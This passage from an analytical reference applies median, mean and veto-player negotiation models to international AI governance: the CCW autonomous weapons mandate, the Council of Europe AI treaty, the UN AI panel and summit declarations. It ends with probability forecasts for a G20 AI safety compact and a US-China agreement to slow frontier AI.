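
The October positions widen every range. They also bring the weighted mean within three points of the result if the two great powers count as fifty states each and the 59 states wanted no more than "an instrument", but nobody would have picked that combination in advance. The veto-player prediction is more robust in that every version excludes a mandate to negotiate, but the number it predicts is not robust. A forecaster who had put Russia at 10 would have expected at most an extension of the old mandate and missed the result by 15 points, the same error as always guessing 50.

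Several observers made forecasts before the conference, but none used a model or stated a probability. On 14 October Løvold expected the United States and Russia to push for voluntary measures, a form of consensus that gave each of them a veto, and an extension without a firm deadline. The two countries obtained the consensus clause and kept voluntary measures possible, but the mandate ends in 2028. The title of *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, was pessimistic. On the Saturday before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, told a radio interviewer that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States agreed to any legal restrictions in the CCW (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

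The veto-player model correctly ruled out a mandate to negotiate in the autonomous weapons talks, whether it used October positions or later ones. The median and almost every version of the mean wrongly predicted a mandate. All these predictions were calculated after the event, whereas observers without a model had forecast the lack of binding rules beforehand.

### Instructions, closed doors and careful wording

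In Geneva, the Russian head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. If that was true, no argument in the room could have changed the Russian position until Moscow changed its instructions, and it was 4:00 there when the 2:00 draft appeared. The other delegations could not check whether the claim was true or a tactic.

An instruction of this kind also differs from an ideal point. A state that cares only about distance will accept a word it dislikes if the rest of the text moves far enough toward its position. By 2:00 the majority had given up the protocol, its deadline and any promise that the result would be binding, but Russia still objected to the verb. A mandate to "negotiate voluntary guidelines" would lie low on the scale, yet the delegation might have had to refuse it.

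Russia may have had good reason to care about the verb. Both "negotiate" and "elaborate" come with the words "by consensus", so Russia could block the final text under either. But a government that has agreed to negotiate a treaty has more to explain if it then blocks one than a government that has only agreed to elaborate something. The fight was probably about how hard it would be to justify a veto in 2028.

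The closed meetings also affected what a delegation risked by asking for a deletion, because from Monday observers, journalists and the EU delegation could not see who asked for which one. Closed meetings can also help a compromise, since a delegation can give way without being seen to. But in Løvold's account, the majority made most of the concessions that night, so secrecy doesn't seem to have made Russia more flexible. Closed meetings also leave forecasters no record of the positions taken, which they would need to build the next model.

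Much of the drafting was about legal distinctions that a single scale can't represent. To "codify" law means to write down rules that already bind states, and to "progressively develop" it means to add new ones. Russia holds that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how to exercise human control, so it can accept a long text that codifies existing law but reject a short one that adds to it. Friday's "framework protocol" confused almost everyone, because the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached. Large delegations have lawyers in the room who can say what such a phrase would commit them to. A small delegation may have a single diplomat who covers several conferences and has little time to ask the ministry when a mandate goes through six or seven versions in one night. If that matters, the states with the most legal staff have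 more influence over the wording than any model based on votes or vetoes would predict.

Vague wording may explain why 128 states could agree at all. The adopted text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, so Austria can read it as a step towards a protocol and Russia as permission to go on discussing. Suppose Austria places the text at 45 on the scale and Russia places it at 25. Each then sees the text as closer to what it wants than if both placed it at 35, which makes the text easier to adopt than the model predicts. The reactions fit this explanation. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" while conceding that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) presents the decision as an agreement,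 while the Associated Press headline mentions "no firm commitment".

The disagreement returns when someone has to apply the text. The 2023 formula postponed the question of a binding instrument for three years, and the 2026 text postponed it for two more. States also protect themselves with their own statements. On the expert group's last day in September, Turkey asked for the record to show that nothing in the report limited legitimate research or required states to share source code, according to a UN transcript.

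### The case for consensus in the CCW

Defenders of the rule argue that it keeps the states that build and use these weapons in the negotiations. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties do not bind the United States, Russia or China. Britain told the preparatory committee in September that the CCW is "uniquely suited" to the subject, and wanted any future process to keep drawing on legal, military and technical expertise. Presenting the expert group's report, In den Bosch said that differences remained but that states with very different security interests had still written down common ground. Switzerland, which presided over the review conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

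The same two powers that accepted "elements of an instrument" in 2023 accepted "an instrument" in 2026, a move of 15 points in three years on the scale above. At that pace the CCW would agree to negotiate a protocol in 2035, though three years is a short trend to extrapolate from.

Critics reply that the presence of military powers matters only if they accept limits there that they would otherwise have refused. The convention's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible", and that a state can exploit this by withholding agreement. The dispute over observers supports that view, since Russia could stop whole meetings over who spoke when, a question many other UN bodies would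 have settled by a vote.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that Austria had also warned in September 2025 that a poor definition of autonomous weapons, adopted only to reach consensus, could damage discussions "for decades or even centuries". The United States answered that states needed both quality and consensus and that it was confident the group could achieve both. A similar worry had led fifty states to refuse the cluster munitions protocol. Austria and its allies took that risk when they accepted the text of 21 November, though a mandate does less harm than a bad definition would, because it permits no weapon and expires in two years.

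Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, and Herlofson had already urged Norway to prepare a parallel process. The spatial model suggests that such a process could also help inside the CCW. Russia, at 20, accepted texts up to 40 because it regarded a lapsed mandate as 20 points from its own position. If it had expected failure to lead to a widely supported treaty elsewhere, which it disliked twice as much as a lapsed mandate, it would have accepted texts up to 60, and the 2:00 text at 50 would have passed. There is some evidence that this can work, since the United States changed course on cluster munitions in 2007 after Norway had started its own talks. In 2026 the majority was large enough to make a treaty outside the CCW but had not begun the process, and Russia could tell this from the majority's fear of leaving with nothing.

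Article 8 of the CCW offers a smaller step, which Stop Killer Robots has pointed out to governments. A majority of the members can ask for a special conference on a new protocol, and the 66 that were ready to negotiate would be just enough. But the article doesn't clearly exempt that conference from consensus, because states adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, and the 1980 conference adopted the convention's text without a vote.

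This reference puts the chance that the CCW adopts a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028 at 5 percent. Russia, the United States and Israel would each have to drop their opposition, and the next American president does not take office until January 2029. The veto-player model predicts that the expert group will produce either a text that restates existing law, perhaps with voluntary measures, or no agreed text. A protocol with new prohibitions that Russia and the United States did not block would refute the model. Extrapolating from the 163 votes of October 2026 would predict such a protocol.

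## The first international AI agreements, 2023 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons cover one military use of AI, but governments have already concluded broader agreements on civilian AI. The Council of Europe negotiated a treaty by consensus, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that needed only a majority, and four summits issued declarations that governments could decline to endorse. These procedures gave reluctant governments different ways to influence the result.

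### The Council of Europe's treaty and private companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence spent two years drafting a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council adopted in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists as negotiators the 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

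The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described an American-led push in June 2023 to leave them out. The next month the committee's chair circulated a draft, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), that mixed agreed provisions with new proposals, marked with asterisks. A second reading that autumn did not settle the question. By early 2024 both sides had changed their positions, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The American-led group, which included Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain, now wanted states to be able to "opt in" their companies and threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies automatically. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out.

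The committee finished the text in March 2024. Under Article 3, every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party has only a vague duty to address the risks. It can choose whether to apply the treaty's own rules or take "other appropriate measures", but must declare its choice.

The dispute fits on a scale of how far the treaty binds private companies:

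- 0: no treaty rules on private companies, which is also the reversion point, since without a treaty there would be none.
- 25: states may opt in.
- 75: states may opt out.
- 100: the treaty covers companies in every member state.

The final wording is at about 40. The models can be applied by assuming that the 27 EU members were at 75 and the five states in the American-led group were at 25. The other 25 states left little public record on this point, so placing them at 50 is a guess. All these placements were made after the talks.

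| Prediction | The 46 members | All 57 states | All 57, with the EU as one actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean, equal weights | 64 | 60 | 47 |
| Veto players | At most 50 | At most 50 | At most 50 |
| **Result** | **40** | **40** | **40** |

The United States would need 76 times the weight of each other state to bring the mean for all 57 states down to 40. But the European Commission negotiated for the EU, and if the EU counts as one actor, the mean is only seven points too high. The models are hard to tell apart here because the largest group of positions is a guess.

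The forecast also depends on the date of the positions used. If the United States wanted to exclude companies altogether in June 2023, its ideal point was 0. A veto-player model would then have forecast that the treaty would contain nothing on private companies or that the United States would stay out. With positions from nine months later, the same model allowed any outcome up to 50.

The veto-player prediction also needs an explanation, because the United States was not a member of the Council and had no vote. One possibility is that Britain, which was in the same group, could have used its vote as a formal veto. Another is that the Europeans considered the United States indispensable. GPPi, a Berlin research institute, notes that non-members can join Council of Europe conventions, so the organization can set legal standards with global reach. The EU's own AI Act, which regulates companies,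 was about to come into force, and a strict treaty among Europeans would have added little to it. The treaty's main value therefore lay in the countries outside the EU that it could bring in.

Keeping them required concessions. Vladislava Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiating documents and concluded that the drafters had lowered the level of protection (Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes the talks as an example of the trade-off between breadth and depth.

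The concession worked in the short run. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, along with the EU and seven other states (European Commission (2025)), and Canada and Japan signed the following February. But signing doesn't oblige a government to ratify, and the American administration that took office in January 2025 has opposed international AI rules. The Europeans had permanently weakened the treaty in exchange for an American commitment that depended on an election two months after the signing.

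The veto-player model correctly allowed the final wording of the Council of Europe treaty when it used positions from early 2024, but not when it used those from June 2023. The median and mean predictions were 7 to 35 points too high. All these predictions were calculated after the outcomes were known.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In 2024 the members of the United Nations agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left the details to a negotiation that Costa Rica and Spain led from January 2025. Their ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, were the proposers. In June they told delegations that they had based their second revision of the draft on the states' edits and on "bridging proposals" for the points in dispute (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández 2025).

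The May draft had included a "Plenary on AI", a General Assembly body that would meet twice a year, and an independent committee of 20 to choose the panel's members, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, an alliance of civil society groups that followed the talks. The June revision removed both and had the Secretary-General recommend the members instead. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group, called the change a "clear regression". It also objected to a new limit to non-military uses, because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. Later drafts kept the limit and stated it more firmly.

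The negotiators changed the plan for a follow-up text in almost every draft:

| 2025 | What governments would do after the first dialogue |
|---|---|
| 15 May | Consult on a General Assembly declaration on AI governance |
| 24 June | Prepare a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| 17 July | Negotiate a declaration of "common understandings" |
| 26 August (adopted) | Hold consultations to agree on common understandings |

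CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) calls the June plan for a resolution a contentious point and the August change the most significant one in the final text. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put the July draft, which was supposed to be final, under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted a weaker version more than five weeks later, so at least one government had presumably objected, though the drafts do not show which.

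The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On the same morning, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and lost by 114 to 1, but it did not demand one on the AI resolution.

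This did not mean that the United States supported the Dialogue or the panel. A month later the American representative rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council, and the United States stayed away from its launch (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the panel's 40 members and called it "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The members were approved by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay voting against along with the United States (United Nations, 2026, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian nominee. Newsday reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

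If the United States had held a veto, the veto-player model would have predicted that the panel would not be created. In the General Assembly, however, an objection only leads to a vote, and the February result suggests that the United States would have lost a vote in August too.

It is harder to explain why a majority of that size gave up the declaration. The facilitators and the EU valued consensus for its own sake, and governments may have thought a declaration would be of little use if the United States opposed it. The declaration may also have had many more opponents than the panel did. China and Russia voted for the panel, but that doesn't show whether they wanted the UN to negotiate rules. No one can calculate a median or mean position without a record of who objected to what.

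The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. When a journalist asked whether there would be a joint statement, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador pointed to a summary that the two co-chairs would write themselves (United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The 18-page summary appeared in September. Governments did not have to approve it and could not block it, so a spatial model has nothing to predict.

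The summary names four areas of "emerging convergence": the promise of AI for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation (United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Convergence on human rights is doubtful. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, found no mention of human rights in the statements of Turkey, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Access to the technology did recur as a subject. The omissions give little support to the claim of convergence on human rights, though they don't show that these countries oppose them.

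Governments will begin to test these areas of agreement when the Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) predicts that universal membership, which gives the forum its legitimacy, will make it hard for members to agree on more than the minimum they can all accept.

A majority-vote model correctly predicted whether the panel would exist, while a veto-player model that gave the United States a veto predicted this incorrectly. The mean cannot be used to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and no model can be scored on the follow-up text. These predictions were made after the event.

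### Declarations that governments can decline

A summit declaration is not binding, and a government that dislikes one can decline to sign, which changes what a spatial model predicts. In the five-state example, the state at 10 doesn't sign and the other four do, so the host at 60 loses one signature but gets exactly the text it wants.

The host must now decide whether the fifth state's signature is worth moving the text from 60 to 20. A host that values the signature less than those 40 points will leave the text alone. The forecaster's main task is then to predict who will sign, and the wording depends on how much the host wants every state to sign.

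Britain started the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India held the next three.

| Summit | Signatories | Strongest commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Work together to identify the risks of the most capable AI systems, including "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Develop proposals on the thresholds at which AI risks become severe, in time for the next summit |
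| Paris, February 2025 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union | Improve coordination of international AI governance; nothing specific on safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | At least 88 countries and international organizations | Voluntary projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI |

The Seoul figures are for the ministers' statement. Only ten countries and the EU backed a separate leaders' declaration. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, which had the most specific text on safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris but signed again in New Delhi.

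The American refusal fits the model, since the new administration wanted less regulation and the Paris text promised more coordination than the administration would accept. Britain's refusal does not fit, because in the model a state that wants strict safety rules prefers a weak text to none. Bruun and colleagues report that the British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", and that some commentators thought it also disapproved of the summit's turn away from safety. The model can explain Britain's refusal only by adding a second scale, perhaps closeness to Washington, or by assuming that a weak text can make a strong one harder to get. Fifty states made that argument against the cluster munitions protocol. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, urged governments not to sign in Paris because the text contained so little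 on safety.

The model also implies that the other countries could adopt a stricter text once the United States left, but the Paris text stayed weak on safety. American reluctance can't explain this, because France, the host, didn't want a stricter text. It had already renamed the event the AI Action Summit and built the programme around access, jobs and sustainability. Bruun and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio, who led an international scientific report on AI safety, had no place in the official programme to present it.

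For the Paris summit, a veto-player model that treated every invited state as a veto player would have wrongly predicted either no declaration or one that the United States could sign. A version that lets states choose whether to join correctly predicts a declaration without the United States, but wrongly predicts that Britain would sign. These predictions, too, were made after the event. Nobody recorded states' positions on a common scale before the summits, so the median and mean positions cannot be calculated.

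### Did the texts weaken as more governments joined?

The two declarations with fewer than 30 signatories have stronger commitments on safety than the two with more than 60, as the trade-off between breadth and depth predicts. With only four declarations, however, this pattern would appear one time in six even if size and strength were unrelated.

Other things changed at the same time. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the second and third summits. The hosts also invited more countries, so the list of signatories would probably have grown whatever the text said. The later declarations were weaker only on some issues. Paris and New Delhi offered much more on access to AI, which many of the new signatories wanted. On a scale of help for poorer countries, the texts became stronger as membership grew.

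The UN resolution and the Council of Europe treaty do not settle the question either. The UN text lost its declaration while the number of negotiating states stayed the same. Negotiators dropped the treaty's strict rule on companies to keep five states in, and those states' threats not to sign are direct evidence of this motive. For the summits, the only evidence is a coincidence of timing.

### Does vague wording count as agreement?

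Most of these texts are vague enough that governments can disagree about what they agreed to. The Council of Europe's "other appropriate measures" could mean a law as strict as the EU's or a voluntary code. Someone who thinks the duty is empty would score the outcome at 25, the same as a plain opt-in, while someone who takes it seriously might score it at 50. With all 57 states counted separately, the veto-player limit of 50 is off by 25 points on the first reading and 0 on the second, and the mean of 60 is off by 35 and 10, so the veto-player limit is closer on both. If the EU counts as one actor, which prediction is closer depends on the reading.

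A stricter test is whether a government could break the commitment in a way others would notice. The texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi fail this test. The UN resolution passes because the Assembly had to appoint a panel and hold a dialogue by certain dates. The Council of Europe treaty passes on a narrow point, because each party must declare how it will deal with companies. The Seoul statement only just passes. It set a deadline for proposals on risk thresholds, and the Paris declaration that followed contained no thresholds.

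A forecaster's score depends heavily on what counts as agreement. A forecaster who was certain that each of the six processes would end in agreement gets a perfect Brier score of 0 if any text counts. If only checkable commitments count, the same forecasts score 0.5, twice as bad as answering 50 percent every time. The sample also favors forecasts of agreement, because all six processes ended with a text.

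The strict test misses what vague texts can start. The Bletchley declaration contains nothing a government could be caught breaking, yet the meeting led to Bengio's scientific report and to the Seoul summit, where 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A forecaster can reasonably count any adopted text when predicting whether talks will continue, but should count only commitments that a government could visibly break when predicting whether that government will have to change its behaviour. The forecaster has to choose the test before the talks end, because afterwards a vague text could be counted as an agreement or as a failure, whichever made the forecast look correct.

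## Forecasts for AI safety agreements still to be negotiated

Most commitments in the first AI agreements were too vague for anyone to catch a government breaking them. Britain wants firmer ones in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

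- Human control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Disclosure: developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent checks: outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- Beneficial use: AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). But Britain also needs a deal, because Burnham has put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). If the talks fail, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a law for some time, which gives it a reason to accept a weak text.

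The forecasts below date from 7 December 2026, before that month's G20 summit in Miami. The scales and positions are this reference's own.

### What the G20 agreed in September 2026

The G20 has already negotiated over AI once this year, at a meeting of ministers that the United States hosted as G20 president in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said beforehand that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public safety, and the EU's AI Act was already in force. *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (Yicai, 2026) reports that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for international standards.

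Every G20 member nevertheless adopted the American proposal, the Carolina Principles. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) calls this a win for the Trump administration. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) tells governments to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to write new ones only where existing law leaves gaps.

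The models can be tested on a scale where 0 is a text that relies on existing law alone, 25 allows new rules only to fill gaps in existing law, 75 supports common international safety rules, and 100 creates an international regulator. Without a text, each member would regulate as it liked, so the reversion point is 50. The United States was at 0, Canada at about 60, and the EU and China at about 75. These four positions have a median of 68 and a mean of 53. The veto-player model predicts no agreement, because the United States would accept nothing above 50 and the others would accept nothing below it. The actual text scores 25.

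Canada, the EU and China accepted a text at least 25 points outside the range the model gives them, but distances on this scale overstate how much a government concedes by signing. The principles are not binding, and the EU can argue that the AI Act fills a gap in existing law. Governments may also have disliked being the only one to refuse. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that members sometimes "stay out of consensus to make a point", and that this time nobody did.

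The median, the mean and the veto-player model were all wrong about the September text. These predictions were calculated after the event.

### Four scales for the Manchester Compact

On each scale, 0 means that the G20 has no text on the subject.

| Element | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Leaders endorse the principle | Governments promise to make developers able to monitor and stop their systems | Governments use the same tests of this ability | Binding rule with international inspectors |
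| Disclosure | Leaders encourage openness | Governments adopt a common voluntary form for reporting incidents | Governments require reports and share them | Binding duty to report to an international body |
| Independent checks | Leaders welcome outside testing | Governments promise outside experts access to the most capable models | Governments accept each other's tests under common standards | International inspectors |
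| Beneficial use | Leaders endorse growth and access | Voluntary joint projects | Funded projects and common bans on misuse | Binding duties to share benefits and prevent misuse |

The reversion point is 0 on human control, disclosure and independent checks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six themes of the September statement, and safety is not among them. In a passage that the G20 Research Group reproduces, the principles do mention testing, but as a way to bring products to market faster. The reversion point on beneficial use is 25 because the September text already endorses growth and wider adoption.

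### Where eight members stand

The United States is the most reluctant. In June 2026 it rejected a global governance framework for AI (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026), and in September President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). Its position is not quite at 0, though. In November Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries had also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents.

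China does not oppose international oversight if it takes place within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That puts China in the middle on human control and lower on checks designed in London. At the September meeting, its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, argued for open-source AI and shared research, which puts China high on beneficial use.

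There is less evidence on the others. Jiji Press's *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reports that Japan's minister talked about growth through the use of AI. India's numbers are based on the declaration of the summit it hosted in February 2026, which offered voluntary projects and wider access. Russia's numbers have the weakest support. RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) reports disagreements over parts of the Miami declaration, which contains little about AI safety, so the numbers draw on Russia's position that each state should decide how to exercise human control over autonomous weapons.

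| Member | Human control | Disclosure | Independent checks | Beneficial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Britain (proposer) | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Canada | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| China | 50 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Japan | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| India | 40 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Russia | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| United States | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| *Reversion point* | *0* | *0* | *0* | *25* |
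| **Median** | **45** | **35** | **35** | **60** |
| **Mean, equal weights** | **49** | **43** | **40** | **60** |
| **Mean, United States and China weighted five times** | **42** | **34** | **30** | **60** |
| **Veto players** | **At most 40** | **At most 40** | **At most 20** | **At most 55** |

On every element, Britain wants more than the veto players will accept, so the proposer model puts the text at the top of each veto-player range. The models' forecasts for disclosure and beneficial use are too close for the result to show which model is more accurate. The forecasts differ most on independent checks, where the median and both means predict something between a friendly mention and a real promise of access, while the veto-player model allows little more than a mention.

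The median also depends on whether France, Germany and Italy, which are G20 members in their own right, are counted separately from the EU. If they are, and they share the EU's position, the median rises from 45 to 60 on human control and from 35 to 50 on independent checks, but the veto-player limits do not change.

Britain could do slightly better by treating the four elements as one package. If the United States cares equally about all four, a failed negotiation leaves it a total of 65 points from its ideal. A package of 40 on human control, 30 on disclosure, 30 on checks and 50 on beneficial use leaves it 60 points away, so it would accept. Britain would gain ten points on checks by giving up ten on disclosure and five on beneficial use. Larger trades are difficult because the United States wants less than every other member on beneficial use, the one element where Britain could have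 offered it something.

Technical problems, as well as politics, limit human control of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Governments can therefore promise to require monitoring before anyone can certify that it will be enough.

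### Changing one input at a time

The table below leaves out beneficial use. Each cell lists the predictions for human control, disclosure and independent checks, in that order. The weighted mean counts the United States and China five times.

| Change | Veto-player limit | Weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 40, 20 | 42, 34, 30 | 45, 35, 35 |
| United States wants 0 on all three | 0, 0, 0 | 36, 28, 27 | 45, 35, 35 |
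| United States 20 points stricter on all three | 60, 40, 40 | 48, 40, 36 | 45, 40, 35 |
| An accident makes failure 20 points worse for every member | 60, 60, 40 | 42, 34, 30 | 45, 35, 35 |
| Text issued without the United States | 60, 40, 40 | 52, 40, 39 | 50, 40, 40 |

The American position affects the veto-player result most. If the United States wants nothing, the limit falls to 0 on all three elements. If the United States moves the same distance the other way, the limit rises by less, because Russia and India become the most reluctant members. The weighted mean never moves more than ten points, and the median never more than five.

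The American position is also hard to pin down, because the administration is divided. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes a contest for influence between the Commerce Department and the White House's science and technology office. The White House had finished a framework for reviewing some advanced models before release but had not published it, and officials were still debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed any new regulator. If the Commerce Department's testing centre became the model for outside checks, the American position on those checks might rise to 30. If the administration dropped the review framework, the position would be 0.

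The accident row assumes a cost of 20 and leaves the members' ideal points unchanged. The 20 is arbitrary, but each extra point of cost raises the limit by one. The cost of failure mattered a great deal in the tests on EU budget rules, so this input deserves attention. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that a crisis could produce lasting international rules if governments prepare for one. It recommends drafting treaty texts that they could adopt quickly and agreeing red lines in advance. Without a draft, governments may spend the weeks when alarm is greatest arguing about definitions.

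An accident could also push governments apart, for example if one blamed another's companies or spies. The effect depends on who is harmed, too. Burnham made his proposal days after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that he thought AI tools had enabled, but the attack had no obvious effect on the American position.

The September agreement also suggests raising the model's veto-player limits to 65, 65 and 45, on the assumption that every member will sign a non-binding text up to 25 points outside its range. This report does not use the higher limits, because Canada and the EU were accepting a text from the United States, with which they have trade and security disputes to manage, and the United States has less reason to make the same concession to Britain.

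The G20 can issue a text without one member, as its leaders did in Johannesburg in November 2025 when the United States boycotted the summit. Leaving out Russia instead would change nothing, because the United States is at least as reluctant as Russia on every element. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China.

The arithmetic from the treaty cases supports this. Suppose the United States accounts for a share w of frontier AI development and ignores any text it has not signed. On human control, a text at 60 without the United States is stricter on average than a text at 40 with it only if w is below a third. The threshold is a half on checks, and on disclosure leaving the United States out gains nothing. The three developers whose heads Burnham called or planned to call, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,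 are all American or American-owned, so w is almost certainly above both thresholds.

This reference puts the chance that all G20 members adopt a text in 2027 saying that humans must keep control of AI at 50 percent. This figure is based on a 65 percent chance that the United States accepts such a text, an 85 percent chance that Russia does, and a 90 percent chance that all the other members do. If the United States refuses, Britain would probably publish a text with the willing members. The overall chance of that outcome is about 20 percent.

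### An agreement to slow frontier AI

A pacing agreement would deliberately hold back the most capable AI systems, for example by capping the computing power used to train one model or by making developers wait before using a new model to build the next. Governments would have to do more under it than under the Compact, because they would have to restrain the same companies they hope will win.

The United States and China could agree on this without the other G20 members. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that their September summit followed weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council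 called it the "AI Dialogue", but their statements were otherwise nearly identical.

An agreement between two governments is easier to reach than one among all 21 G20 members. If each government independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a text, there is an 11 percent chance that all 21 accept it and an 81 percent chance that two do. In talks between only the United States and China, neither Russia nor India can hold up the result. The United States and China can also trade concessions across subjects, since their AI dialogue was one item in a wider summit deal and American rules on exporting advanced chips remain unsettled.

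But a two-state agreement has to work between rivals, so verification is essential. The Carolina Principles could do without it because nobody loses much if another member ignores them. Suppose a government gains 40 points if both sides slow down and loses 60 if it slows down while the other secretly does not. It should sign only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the other will comply. If it would lose 160 points by being cheated, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. Better inspection raises that confidence, but inspectors who could check a training run might also learn how to copy it.

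The other addition to the model is ratification. An American treaty on AI would need the same two-thirds Senate majority as the biological weapons protocol. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political agreement instead, but the next president can drop it. China's concessions might therefore secure American restraint only until January 2029.

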